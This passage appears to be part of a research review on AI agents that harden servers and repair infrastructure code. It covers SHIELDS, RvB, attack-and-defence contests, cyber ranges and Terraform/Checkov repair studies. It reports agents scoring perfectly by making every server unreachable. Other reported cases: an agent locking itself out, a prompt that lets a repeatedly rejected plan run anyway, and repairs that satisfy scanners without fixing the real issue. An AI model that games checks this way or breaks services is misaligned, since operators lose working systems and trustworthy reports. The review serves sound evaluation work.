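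Two researchers drafted a set of categories and revised it while coding about a hundred randomly chosen posts. Three researchers then coded the rest, working in changing pairs. They settled each disagreement as it came up, so they didn't calculate how often they agreed.

The largest group, 79 posts (25%), came from people who needed help configuring a system or service. In 73 posts people were weighing options, and in 67 they lacked general knowledge. In 46 they were looking for guides or tools, and in 43 they had trouble understanding or following a particular measure. A post could count in more than one category.

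The category closest to side effects has 19 posts (6%), from people who had applied a measure and didn't understand what it had done or why errors followed. Ten of the 19 involved guidelines and benchmarks, and the most common motive was compliance with a standard. One administrator was entering commands one at a time to make a server's firewall drop all traffic by default, and lost the SSH connection on the command that blocked outgoing traffic. Another had applied a policy that stopped people from shutting down a workstation without logging in, and asked whether there was any good reason for it after users complained. Busch and colleagues think the policy was a recommendation for servers applied to office computers.

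Related problems occur in other categories too. One user ran a script from the CIS Benchmark for Fedora, a free relative of RHEL. The script edited two login files directly, and `authselect` would no longer apply changes. A published script can therefore bypass `authselect`, just as an improvising agent can.

The 6% is a share of questions, not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people applied the same measures without needing to ask. People who solved the problem themselves, or found an old answer, didn't post. Beginners may be overrepresented, since anyone can ask a question on Stack Exchange. The search terms also probably miss people whose applications failed months after a hardening change, because they would ask about the application and never use the word "hardening". Busch and colleagues warn against treating their counts as statistical results. The posts are better evidence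 of how hardening breaks things than of how often it does, and they show that people apply rules they don't understand even when no AI is involved.

### The cost of leaving settings alone

Administrators leave systems unhardened for fear of breaking something. Stöckle and colleagues studied two municipalities in southern Germany whose systems met 12% and 35% of the rules in a hardening guide available to them. The municipalities said they didn't want to tamper with their systems because they had many different kinds, all of which had to stay available. Administrators at the Technical University of Munich gave the same explanation. By comparison, an earlier study that the researchers cite found that default configurations of Windows 10 and Microsoft Office meet about 17.7% of the corresponding CIS rules on average. Vendors leave defaults loose partly because they have to consider usability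 as well as security, according to *Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides* (2022).

Fear may not be the main reason organisations don't harden their systems. In his dissertation, *A Holistic Approach for Security Configuration*, Stöckle (2024) puts more weight on organisations not knowing that hardening matters, or lacking the processes and tools for it. Over five years he talked to people responsible for security in companies, universities and towns, and almost none of them hardened their systems systematically. He describes this as his experience, not a survey.

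The benefit of hardening is about as poorly measured as the damage. Officials at two federal agencies credited the common Windows settings with protecting their computers from recent malicious code, but GAO found that neither the budget office nor the agencies had developed ways to measure how well the settings worked. The tax inspector general identified no security breach caused by the IRS's slow rollout, but the auditors hadn't assessed the effects of the delay.

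On the Siemens test system, an administrator who applied none of the Benchmark for fear of side effects would have given up 491 usable rules to avoid nine bad ones. Similarly, an agent that changed nothing would cause no side effects but leave the system no more secure. A fair test of an agent therefore has to count the safe fixes it skipped as well as the functions it broke. Ideally, it would also weight those fixes by how much protection they add, since Stöckle and colleagues suspect that a few essential rules might give some systems most of the protection they need.

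Exceptions can also interact. A short minimum password length, wireless access, or letting several users connect over the network might each be tolerable alone, but GAO warned that a workstation with all three is easier for an outsider to get into. Many of the agencies had no process for assessing that combined risk, often because they approved exceptions one at a time.

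## Experiments with agents on running machines

Researchers can evaluate an agent that hardens a machine by counting how many failed checks now pass or by testing whether the machine's services still work. The SHIELDS experiment, which used real STIG findings, only counted checks. The experiments that test services come from contests and exercises in which agents defend machines against attackers. These give better evidence about what agents break, but defending a machine is different work from hardening it, and the agents do it under more pressure.

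### SHIELDS: 110 findings out of 150

Hamara and colleagues developed SHIELDS as a student project at Texas A&M University, with sponsorship from the defence contractor L3Harris. It uses four agents, all running on the same language model. The triage agent decides whether a finding is safe to fix, needs a person's judgement or is too dangerous to fix. The remedy agent plans a fix and carries it out. The review agent judges whether the plan would clear the finding, and the QA (quality assurance) agent looks for harm to the rest of the system. After each fix, OpenSCAP retests only the rule behind that finding, and the remedy agent has up to three attempts.

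The researchers built three virtual machines running Rocky Linux 9, a free system compatible with RHEL, and started every run from a clean copy. These are the findings that each model had fixed by the end:

| Model | Small machine | Medium machine | Large machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 13 | 32 of 60 | 110 of 150 |
| Mercury 2 | 3 of 12 | 31 of 59 | 108 of 150 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 18 | 24 of 62 | 89 of 150 |
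| Gemma 4 26B | 1 of 13 | 26 of 60 | 48 of 150 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 4 of 13 | 18 of 59 | 39 of 150 |
| Trinity Large | 4 of 11 | 22 of 61 | 37 of 150 |

The best result is 73.3% and the worst is 7.7%. Trinity Large has by far the most parameters, about 400 billion, but came last on the large machine. The researchers suspect that skill with tools matters more than model size, because the remedy agent must gather a lot of information about the machine before it can fix anything.

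The 73.3% fix rate also depends on which findings the machine had. The same model fixed 53.3% of findings on the medium machine and 30.8% on the small one. Hamara and colleagues think all three machines share some difficult weaknesses, while the large one also has many easy findings, such as wrong file permissions and outdated packages. An organisation that has already fixed the easy findings with scripts would probably see a rate closer to the small machine's.

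The best model rarely needed its second and third attempts on the large machine, where it fixed 98 of its 110 findings on the first attempt. Nemotron 3 Super relied on them much more. On the medium machine, it had fixed five findings after one attempt and 18 after three.

The paper has an unexplained discrepancy in the number of findings. In the text, the three machines start with about 25, 80 and 250 findings, but in the results table they have 11 to 18, 59 to 62, and 150. The researchers exclude a few rules from automation, but they call the number small, and a count of exactly 150 for all six models looks more like a limit that somebody set. If the large machine had 250 findings and the other 100 stayed unfixed, the best model fixed 44% of the 250.

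The researchers also don't report running OpenSCAP's ready-made scripts on the same machines. They designed SHIELDS partly for rules that have no script, but they don't say how many of the 110 fixed findings already had one. The experiment therefore can't show whether an organisation would benefit from using the agents instead of the scripts, or in addition to them.

A finding counts as fixed if its rule passes. The paper doesn't count broken services, and it describes no applications on the test machines, so there may have been little to break. The process also ends without a scan of the whole baseline, so if one fix undid an earlier one, as happened with OpenSCAP's own scripts on RHEL 8.4, both would still count as successes.

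### Safeguards in the text and in the prompts

The most dependable safeguard in SHIELDS is a fixed filter that runs before triage and doesn't involve a model. It removes every rule about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could destroy data or leave the machine unable to start. The filter doesn't cover the rules on forwarding, root logins, local accounts or full audit logs.

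For those rules, the triage agent has to judge the danger from the finding alone. Its prompt contains the rule's title and severity and up to 900 characters each of the description and the recommended fix. The agent must also state whether the fix affects networking, logins or file systems and whether it needs a reboot. A model can easily tell that turning off forwarding affects networking, but it can't tell whether any containers depend on forwarding, because the prompt has no information about the machine.

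The review agent sees the remedy agent's plan. Its prompt tells it to approve any plan that would resolve the finding, and to reject a plan only if it is actively harmful, creates a new security risk or wouldn't work. A plan that disables forwarding on a container host would resolve the finding. Whether the review agent rejects it as harmful depends on whether the plan mentions the containers.

The QA agent is harder to assess because Hamara and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. According to the paper's text, it judges the plan in a single answer before anything runs, and the remedy agent may proceed only if the review agent and the QA agent both approve. According to the printed prompt, it must verify that a remediation "did NOT introduce serious harm", and it has a tool for running commands on the machine. The process therefore tests the machine's health after a fix only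 if the prompt is accurate, and in that case only the review agent judges the plan in advance.

Even the test in the prompt would miss most of the failures that a compliance fix can cause. Under the prompt, the QA agent should confirm that SSH still works and that critical services, such as the SSH server, the audit daemon and the firewall, are running. It should report a problem only if critical services are down, the machine is unreachable or the fix has clearly broken something important. All three example services keep running and SSH still works on a container host without forwarding, or on a machine that has just locked out its backup server. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem and propose that future review and QA agents take into account the software that a particular machine is supposed to run.

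The paper is also unclear about what happens after a rejection. In the text, a rejected plan goes back to the remedy agent for revision, but the agent's prompt allows only three reviews, followed by an instruction to "proceed with your best plan" if all three end in rejection. A plan that the reviewer considered harmful three times could therefore still run, pass the scan and count as a fixed finding. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The QA agent can recommend a rollback, but the researchers list a formal rollback system as future work.

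The prompt sensibly requires the remedy agent to read a configuration file before changing it, run one command at a time, and avoid any change to the SSH server or firewall that would block SSH. The last instruction mainly protects the agent's own access. It wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from disabling root logins that a backup server needs, since other accounts could still connect.

At the end of a run, SHIELDS collects the successful fixes in an Ansible playbook, which people can then review and test like any other prepared script. But a fix gets into the playbook because its rule passed. If it also broke something nobody tested, running the playbook on a hundred servers will repeat the fault on all of them. The playbook may also be incomplete. Suppose the first attempt at a fix installs a package and then fails, and the second succeeds only because the package is there. A playbook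 with just the successful attempt wouldn't work on a machine without the package.

### Telling a repair from a dead service

An agent can stop an attack on a web page by correcting the page's code or by deleting the page. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, measures the two outcomes separately. The experiment used a pharmacy management web application with ten known security flaws. In each of up to five rounds, an attacking agent looked for flaws and wrote a report on those it could exploit. A defending agent then used the report to edit the code, restarted the application and checked that it was available.

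For each flaw, the researchers record whether the attack still succeeds and whether the service still works. Suppose the ten flaws turn out like this:

| | Service works | Service broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack fails | 5 | 3 |
| Attack succeeds | 1 | 1 |

The true defence rate, here 50%, is the share of flaws for which the attack fails and the service works. The service disruption rate, here 30%, is the share for which the attack fails but the service is broken.

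The third measure, the fake defence rate, has two conflicting definitions. The verbal definition is the share of attacks that fail solely because the patch broke the service, which would be 30%. The formula in the paper's appendix counts every failed attack, which gives 80%. The researchers calculate service disruption by subtracting true defence from fake defence, which works only with the formula's figure (80% − 50% = 30%).

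None of the three measures includes the flaw in the bottom right corner, where the patch broke the service and didn't stop the attack. Four of the ten services in this example are broken, but the disruption rate is only 30%.

In the actual experiment, true defence reached 80% in the third round and 90% in the fifth, and service disruption stayed at zero. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated instead of playing against each other, disruption rose as high as 60%. Huang and colleagues concluded from the logs that the attacker's precise reports kept the defender from making indiscriminate changes to the code.

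That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Even if the ten flaws were independent, zero disruptions in ten cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. They were all in one application, so they probably weren't independent. The researchers' examples of disruption are server errors and missing interfaces. A test for only these problems would miss a page that loads normally but records the wrong quantity of a medicine.

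The same two-part measurement would work for compliance if "the rule check passes" replaced "the attack fails". The fix rate in SHIELDS corresponds to the whole top row of the table, so the published results don't show whether all 110 fixes left the machine working.

The low disruption in RvB probably wouldn't carry over unchanged to STIG fixes. Like the flaws in RvB, a STIG finding is precise, so an agent has little reason to make sweeping changes. But legitimate users rarely depend on a flaw that lets strangers run commands. Container hosts do depend on forwarding, and old appliances on old ciphers, so even a precise fix can break them.

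### Contests with points for uptime

In an attack-and-defence contest, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines. Each team tries to break into the other's machine while securing its own and keeping its services running. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 such matches between teams of AI agents on a platform belonging to Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent logged in over SSH as root and had 15 minutes.

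The platform tested each machine's services throughout the match and awarded up to 200 points for availability. These are the results for the 46 defending agents. The percentages come from the paper, and the counts follow from them:

| What counts as success | Defenders | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patched at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
| Also kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Also had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

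Of the 25 defenders that patched something, 14 (56%) failed to keep full availability. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring how often a language model breaks a running machine while securing it, but the researchers withheld credit for any loss of availability, including losses that the agent later repaired and losses unrelated to the patch. They give the example of an agent that broke the machine's SSH configuration, which was outside its task but is clearly a side effect. Other losses may have had nothing to do with the defender. On a machine called Darron, both teams lost 25 availability points although only one had patched anything and neither had broken in.

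The sample is also small. With 25 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from about 37% to 73%. That assumes the cases were independent, which they may not have been, because opposing teams had identical machines. On the other hand, the platform could detect failures only in the services it tested.

Availability often decided the winner. Of the 23 matches, 12 were draws, and attackers won three by capturing flags, the hidden files that prove a break-in. The other eight went to the team that kept its services running better. The 15.2% figure for complete defence may overstate the defenders' success, because Balassone and colleagues also counted machines that the attacker never found a way into.

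Two of these researchers work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops both CAI, the agent software used in this study, and its own security models. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's broader set of tests, which includes ten more attack-and-defence machines. A program tests every service once a minute. A team earns 13 points each time its service passes and loses points when the service fails. A 20-minute match therefore offers about 260 points for uptime, compared with 300 for capturing both of the opponent's flags.

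Sanz-Gómez and colleagues matched the company's alias1 model against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Services were frequently degraded or down, which they attribute to "catastrophic defensive failures". Either the defender's own patch or the attacker can cause an outage in such a match, so the number of outages wouldn't show how often patches break services. But the result suggests that awarding points for uptime isn't enough to make agents preserve it.

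### Perfect scores for unreachable servers

Some exercises don't award points for uptime. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put defending agents into cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate those of real organisations. On one platform, they scored a defender by the share of flags the attacker failed to capture in an hour. The defenders used either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own equipment.

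The larger of two test networks had 30 machines: ten web servers, ten employees' computers and ten databases. Without a defender, the attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags. With a defender on every machine, or one central defender that could log in to all of them as root, the attacker captured none, and both models scored 100%. The models did this by setting every machine's firewall to drop incoming traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. By Huang's measure, all ten web servers would count as service disruption and none as true defence.

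A compliance agent could do something similar, since baselines commonly require firewalls to refuse unexpected traffic. The hard part is working out which traffic to expect. An agent that blocks everything avoids that work and can still pass a check that covers only the default firewall policy.

In another run on the same network, a defender locked itself out of the one web server it was protecting. Linux firewalls compare each packet with a list of rules and apply a default to any packet that matches none of them. The agent set the default to "drop" before it added rules to allow the connections it wanted. Its own SSH traffic then matched no rule, so it could no longer reach the machine to add the rules. Adding them first would have worked. A firewall change can cut off an SSH session that is already open, which a change to the login rules usually doesn't do.

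This mistake slightly improved the defender's score. Because the web server was unreachable, the attacker could not get into it or an employee's computer behind it, and captured 18 flags instead of 20.

The experiments also used two smaller but more realistic practice networks from the company CYBER RANGES, where success was measured by the number of machines the attacker took over. On one, which imitated the network of a technology company, the alias2-mini defender tried to harden SSH on its own machine by turning off password logins. This is a standard recommendation, and it is safe if the administrator has already installed a key to log in with instead. The agent had not installed a key, or run the one command needed to check for one. Four hours into the exercise, it lost all access and did nothing more to defend the network.

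Claude Opus 4.6 made a subtler mistake on the same network. It reasonably changed the passwords of all the accounts in the company's central directory, but left the monitoring system's factory login unchanged. That system had recorded the commands, including a new administrator password in readable form, and the attacker found the password there. The password would have passed a compliance check on its age, since it was only hours old.

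On the other network, Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out completely, partly with firewall rules that it hadn't saved to disk. A reboot would have erased them, but the attacker never got far enough for this to matter. A check that reads both the running system and its startup files, like ComplianceAsCode's check on forwarding, can catch such omissions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list the unsaved rules among several untested gaps, along with default passwords that the agent hadn't changed.

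These are single incidents, and the researchers warn that results vary between runs. The incidents show that current agents, including one running on a frontier model, can make such mistakes, but they don't show how often.

### Putting a price on disruption

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defensive agents on a network of 37 virtual machines. Its scoring system penalized every outage, so an agent that shut everything down would score badly. Some of the agents used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, and one followed a simple rule. They could only switch a machine off or block its traffic with the rest of the network. None of them were language models, but the scoring method would work for any agent.

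An outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each time step in which the attacker controls a machine, the defender receives a penalty equal to the machine's confidentiality and integrity ratings added together. For each step in which the defender has switched a machine off, the penalty is its availability rating, and blocking a machine's traffic carries half that penalty. The final score is the sum of all penalties over a two-hour exercise, so lower is better.

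The following averages are for an attacker that headed straight for the payroll server while simulated employees went about their work:

| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Learning agent trained with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
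| Learning agent trained without false alarms | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |

With each row down the table, the damage from the attack falls and the total cost rises. The automated defenders stopped more of the attack than the people did, but they also disabled many healthy machines, mostly because the simulated employees' ordinary work set off false alarms, which the people were much better at recognising. A finding about a setting that somebody chose deliberately is rather like a false alarm, and a script or agent that fixes every finding behaves like the defender that acts on every alert.

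Taking no action gave the best result here because this attacker took over few valuable machines. Against an attacker that explored more widely, the human operators' total was 2,875, compared with 8,597 for the better learning agent, 10,875 for no action and 12,157 for the simple rule. The human averages are rough because there were only five operators, three facing the first attacker and two facing the second.

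The ranking also depends on the ratings. On the figures in the table, damage from the attack would have to count about 3.4 times as heavily before the better learning agent beat doing nothing. An organisation that scored compliance agents this way would likewise have to decide how many hours of a broken payroll system it would accept to remove one CAT II finding. Nyberg and colleagues caution that a single number may not capture everything that users and operators need.

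### From defending a machine to passing a scan

The mistakes in these exercises could easily happen in compliance work. An agent working through STIG findings uses the same tools to edit the same SSH and firewall settings, and often connects to the machine in the same way. Even with no attacker, it locks an administrator out if it turns off password logins before a key is set up, or sets the firewall to block incoming traffic by default before allowing SSH.

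Rates from contests, such as the 56% from the Hack The Box matches, could be too high or too low for compliance work. A contest defender has 15 or 20 minutes and an opponent who is already trying to get in, so briefly cutting off a service may be a sensible risk. A compliance agent can usually take an hour to read the logs before it changes anything, which should help it to break less. But contest machines run a few services that the organisers test constantly, with no forgotten backup jobs or clients that connect once a quarter. A compliance agent may also change a hundred settings on one machine, whereas a contest defender could succeed by patching a single weakness. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters most.

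Balassone and colleagues also didn't compare the availability results with those of human defenders given the same 15 minutes, or of a prepared script, on the same machines. Any defender working that quickly might have caused some of the lost availability.

The choice of models also limits the evidence. Hamara and colleagues mostly used models that anyone can download, partly because organisations with strict security rules may be unable to send data to an outside provider. The pharmacy experiment used Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the contests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Alias Robotics' own model. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in any of these experiments, was tested on defending networks but not on working through a security baseline.

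Newer models may well avoid the simpler mistakes, such as changing firewall settings in the wrong order, but it is less clear that they would stop making servers unreachable. Opus 4.6 and the much smaller alias2-mini both made servers unreachable on the 30-machine network, and under the scoring rules, keeping the web servers available would not have raised either model's score.

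## Experiments with agents that repair infrastructure definitions

Researchers have counted thousands of regressions in these experiments, but most are security regressions that a scanner found rather than functions that stopped working. An infrastructure definition is a text file, so a scanner can check it before any of the cloud resources it describes exist. This makes experiments cheap, because a model can edit the file and the scanner can check it again without anyone building a server. However, it also means that the experiments include no running system that a bad edit could break.

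Most of these studies use Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from infrastructure definitions, and Checkov, an open-source scanner. The models usually have less freedom than the agents in SHIELDS. A fixed program sends the model a file and some scan results, then collects the edited file, so the model can't run commands or explore the system.

### Two ways to count a regression

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) is the largest study. Each run began with one of 458 written requests for infrastructure on Amazon Web Services (AWS). A model wrote the Terraform code, and a program checked its syntax, scanned it with Checkov and returned any errors to the model for repair. This continued until the code passed every check or the model had made five repairs. Each run produced a series of versions, called a timeline, and the study has 5,968 timelines.

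Agyekum and Santos tracked 30 Checkov rules that correspond to the CIS Benchmark for AWS. After each repair, they compared all 30 results with those for the previous version, a kind of rescan that the SHIELDS experiment lacked. They could make 4,440 such comparisons.

The comparison is difficult because one rule can apply to several resources in the same file. If a file defines two storage buckets and only one is encrypted, Checkov lists the encryption rule under both "passed" and "failed". Standard detection counts a regression if a rule is on the passed list before the repair and on the failed list after it. Strict detection counts one only if the rule is only on the passed list before the repair and only on the failed list after it.

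In the researchers' own example, both buckets are encrypted, and then the model restructures the code and one of them loses its encryption. Standard detection counts this as a regression. Strict detection doesn't, because the other bucket still passes. The definitions give these results for other cases:

| Before the repair | After the repair | Standard | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both buckets encrypted | One encrypted | regression | no regression |
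| Both encrypted | Neither encrypted | regression | regression |
| One encrypted | Neither encrypted | regression | no regression |
| One encrypted | The same one encrypted | regression | no regression |
| Both encrypted | Both buckets deleted | no regression | no regression |

Standard detection therefore reports a regression in the fourth case, where nothing changed. Strict detection misses the first and third cases, where a bucket lost its encryption.

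At least one regression appeared in 823 timelines (13.8%) under standard detection and in 194 (3.3%) under strict detection. Agyekum and Santos attribute most of the gap to measurement artefacts and defend 3.3% as the conservative figure, although they advise people who run live systems to investigate standard alerts too. The whole gap can't be called an artefact, because it includes cases like their own two-bucket example. They don't say how many of the 629 timelines flagged only under standard detection contain a real loss, so the true share should lie somewhere between 3.3% and 13.8%.

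Both percentages are also lowered by timelines in which no regression could have appeared. The 5,968 timelines yielded only 4,440 comparisons, so at least 1,528 had no pair of versions to compare, in some cases because the first version passed everything. Excluding such timelines, the rates are at least 18.5% and 4.4%.

The definition of a regression can also change how the models compare. In some runs, the program also gave the model relevant passages from CIS documentation. In those runs, Mistral Large had standard regressions in 33% to 41% of timelines, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its output, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had them in 2% to 5%. Under strict detection, neither model had any regressions in 2,226 timelines. For the other runs, the logs don't record which model wrote the code.

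Rules about access permissions account for the largest share of standard regressions (38.5%) but only 9.2% of strict ones, most of which

 involve other rules, with networking the largest group at 42.6%. A request for access permissions usually produces several resources, such as a role and a policy, so the same rule often passes for one resource and fails for another.

### Rewriting more than the finding requires

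To find the causes of regressions, Agyekum and Santos used a program to compare the code before and after each repair that had introduced one. The program labelled a repair "resource restructuring" if the number of resource blocks had changed by two or more, or if a type of resource had appeared or disappeared. That label covers 79.0% of the repairs with standard regressions and 68.4% of those with strict ones. In standard mode, small edits that incidentally changed a rule's result account for another 15.5%, and deleted security settings for 3.6%.

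The labelling program tested for restructuring first, so a repair that reorganised the file and also deleted an encryption setting counts only as restructuring. Nobody checked the labels by hand. The researchers also didn't label the repairs that caused no regressions, so the 79.0% figure doesn't measure how much restructuring raises the risk of one.

Repairs with standard regressions changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. Some of this difference may come from file size, because a longer file has more lines to change and more resources that can fail. Still, little stops a model from rewriting too much. The feedback in these loops lists errors but not the rules that the model's last version already passed.

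On a live system, restructuring the code could do much more damage than failing a rule. Terraform matches each block in the file to an existing resource by the block's name. If a model renames a database's block while restructuring the file, Terraform by default plans to destroy the old database and create an empty one. The code in this study had never been used to create resources, so renaming a block did no harm, and none of the rules detected it.

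Later repairs in the same timeline reversed 967 of the 2,639 standard regressions (36.6%), usually at the next repair. But in 28.5% of all timelines, at least one rule went back and forth, for instance from pass to fail and back to pass. The three rules that did this most often all concern access permissions. Agyekum and Santos suspect that the models were switching between versions that each satisfied only some of the requirements.

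### What best-so-far scores hide

The average share of rules passed rose quickly at first, then levelled off and dipped:

| Repairs made | Timelines scanned | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,649 | 73.2% |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% |

According to Agyekum and Santos, earlier studies of such loops reported only the best result so far. If a file's pass rate rises from 70% to 85% and then falls to 80%, its best-so-far score stays at 85%. Because this score can't fall, it doesn't show the dip after the fifth repair.

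The drop in the average after the fifth repair is weak evidence that this repair does harm. Timelines end when the code passes everything, so the harder cases remain, and the last average includes 364 fewer timelines than the one before. This could lower the average even if the fifth repair never made a file worse. Comparisons within timelines are better evidence, and 20.8% of those between the fourth and fifth repairs show a standard regression.

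A best-so-far score is fair if the tool keeps every version and deploys the best one, but it overstates the performance of a tool that deploys the last one. Even the best version may contain a regression. For example, it could pass 25 rules but fail one that an earlier version passed, even though the earlier version passed only 24 in total. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three repairs, since the fourth adds less than half a percentage point.

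Both models were available by December 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that newer models may rewrite less or preserve more of the passing rules.

### Three gates for a repair

Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, tested newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download. The benchmark has 70 flawed files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines. Each model tried to repair each file under three different methods, making 630 runs. A repair counts as verified only if it passes three gates:

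- Checkov can parse the repaired file.
- The rule that the model was supposed to fix no longer fails.
- No rule fails that didn't fail in the original file.

One of the files is a template for AWS virtual servers whose disks aren't encrypted. The correct repair adds `encrypted = true` to the disk settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead changed `associate_public_ip_address` from true to false, so new servers would no longer get a public internet address. The file parsed, and the edit looked like a security improvement, but the disks were still unencrypted. The second gate caught this, and the model found the correct fix on its second attempt.

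If the model had made both changes at once, the repair would have passed all three gates. Any customers who connect directly to those servers over the internet could then no longer reach new servers, but the repair would still count as a success in Chauhan's measurements.

These are the shares of Terraform repairs that passed all three gates:

| Model | One attempt, general request | One attempt, rule and resource named | Up to three attempts, with feedback |
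| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

All 450 Terraform repairs parsed, so the first gate did not separate good repairs from bad ones. On the simpler Kubernetes files, both Claude models passed every gate with every method. Llama's pass rate was 45% with a general request and 100% with feedback, and it produced the only file in the study that didn't parse.

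All three models did worse on Terraform when the prompt told them which rule to fix and where. Chauhan suggests that they repaired only the named resource, while the second gate tests the whole file. The files come from Checkov's own test suite, and many contain several deliberately misconfigured resources. A correct repair to one resource can therefore fail the gate because another resource in the file breaks the same rule. If so, the 32% to 42% understates how often the models repaired the resource they were given. The lower scores may also come from formatting mistakes, which were more likely because this prompt required the model to return the whole file inside a structured data format.

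The third gate can miss regressions for a similar reason. It compares the names of the rules that fail anywhere in the file before and after the repair. If one bucket already fails a logging rule and the repair makes a second bucket fail it too, the list of names stays the same and the gate reports no regression.

Feedback helped the models pass the gates. Opus repaired 17 Terraform files (34%) on its first attempt, 28 more on its second and one on its third, bringing the total to 92%. But the feedback came from the same gates that were used to grade the repairs, so the increase shows that Opus can satisfy a test when it sees the results. Chauhan did not separately test whether the repaired definitions still served their purpose.

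### Deleting the resource

If a model deleted the server template instead of encrypting its disks, the change would normally pass all three gates. Checkov should still parse the file as long as it contains something else, and the encryption rule would have no template left to flag. Removing a resource seldom makes a different rule fail, though it can when a rule requires that resource to accompany another. Neither of Agyekum and Santos's definitions would count the deletion, since a rule that no longer applies to anything is on neither list.

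Chauhan didn't test this case or mention it in the stated limitations. The limitations do include Chauhan's acknowledgment that a repair could rewrite an entire file to correct one setting and still pass, and a proposal that people judge whether repairs preserve the file's intent. Chauhan also measured how much of each file changed, but didn't use that measure to reject repairs. The median Terraform repair by Opus with feedback changed about 15% of the lines, so these repairs probably didn't usually rely on wholesale deletion. However, deleting one of seven similarly sized resources would change about the same share of a file.

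*LLMSecConfig* (Ye, Le and Babar, 2025) reported an earlier and even higher success rate, with the same weakness. Mistral Large 2 successfully repaired 94.3% of 1,000 Kubernetes files from popular public packages, where success meant passing every Checkov check within a limited number of retries. The repairs introduced an average of 0.024 new security issues per file, or about 24 in total.

Ye and colleagues say their system preserves the application's function, but none of their measures tests this. They explain that setting one option to false doesn't always stop a container's programs from gaining extra privileges, because a powerful permission called `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` overrides the option. The repair must therefore remove that permission too. If the program in the container needs the permission to work, the repaired file would still pass even though the program would fail.

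### Scanners that misread code

A scanner can also misjudge the settings it does check. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance software company Vanta, examined code that models had written from scratch. It scored the code against requirements derived from SOC 2, a standard auditors use to assess how companies protect customer data. One scorer searched the text for patterns, and another was a language model instructed to judge what the code meant. They disagreed on 27 of 216 judgments (12.5%), and the pattern scorer was harsher in 21 of those.

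In one case, the code took the number of days to keep backups from a variable, with a default of 30. The scorer checked for a number written there directly and marked the requirement as failed. In another, the code included a safeguard that rejected any attempt to open the database to `0.0.0.0/0`, the address range that covers the whole internet. The scorer flagged the safeguard as open access. A model in a repair loop could clear that finding by deleting the safeguard.

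The scorer also passed code that it should have failed. One Terraform file for a database set `skip_final_snapshot` through a condition that was true everywhere except in production, so deleting a test database would destroy its data without a final backup. The scorer missed this because it was looking for the literal word "true". A person found the mistake only because the manual check for the newest model also included items that the scorer had passed. The manual check of the 216 earlier judgments concentrated on failures, so nobody knows how many false passes remain among them.

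The pattern scorer was deliberately simple, and the study did not measure Checkov's error rate. That rate may be very different, because Checkov's rules read parsed settings instead of searching raw text. But the results in the other studies depend on Checkov, and apart from a few cases that Chauhan inspected by hand, neither Chauhan nor Agyekum and Santos report how often Checkov was wrong.

### From the file to the running service

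The command `terraform plan` goes further than a scan by working out what Terraform would create, change or destroy. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) ran it on 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Of these, 80 (83.3%) cleared the finding the model was supposed to fix, but only 38 (39.6%) produced a valid plan. Many of the files couldn't produce a plan in the test environment even before the model changed them, so the repairs didn't cause all of the failures.

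Only ten of the 96 files passed every Checkov rule afterwards, but the prompt had asked the model to fix one finding and leave everything else alone. The files in which the researchers had planted a single defect give a better measure of side effects. Annotators reviewed 23 repairs to these files and judged all of them to be genuine fixes, but ten of them introduced at least one new finding.

Alsaid and colleagues instead emphasise that ten of 14 reviewed repairs to publicly available code removed the finding but left the underlying danger. Nine of those ten involved the same rule. The annotators found no such repair among 31 cases from a rerun in which the researchers had supplied missing parts. The ten-of-14 figure is therefore a poor guide to repairs in general. The researchers never ran `terraform apply`, the command that would make the changes.

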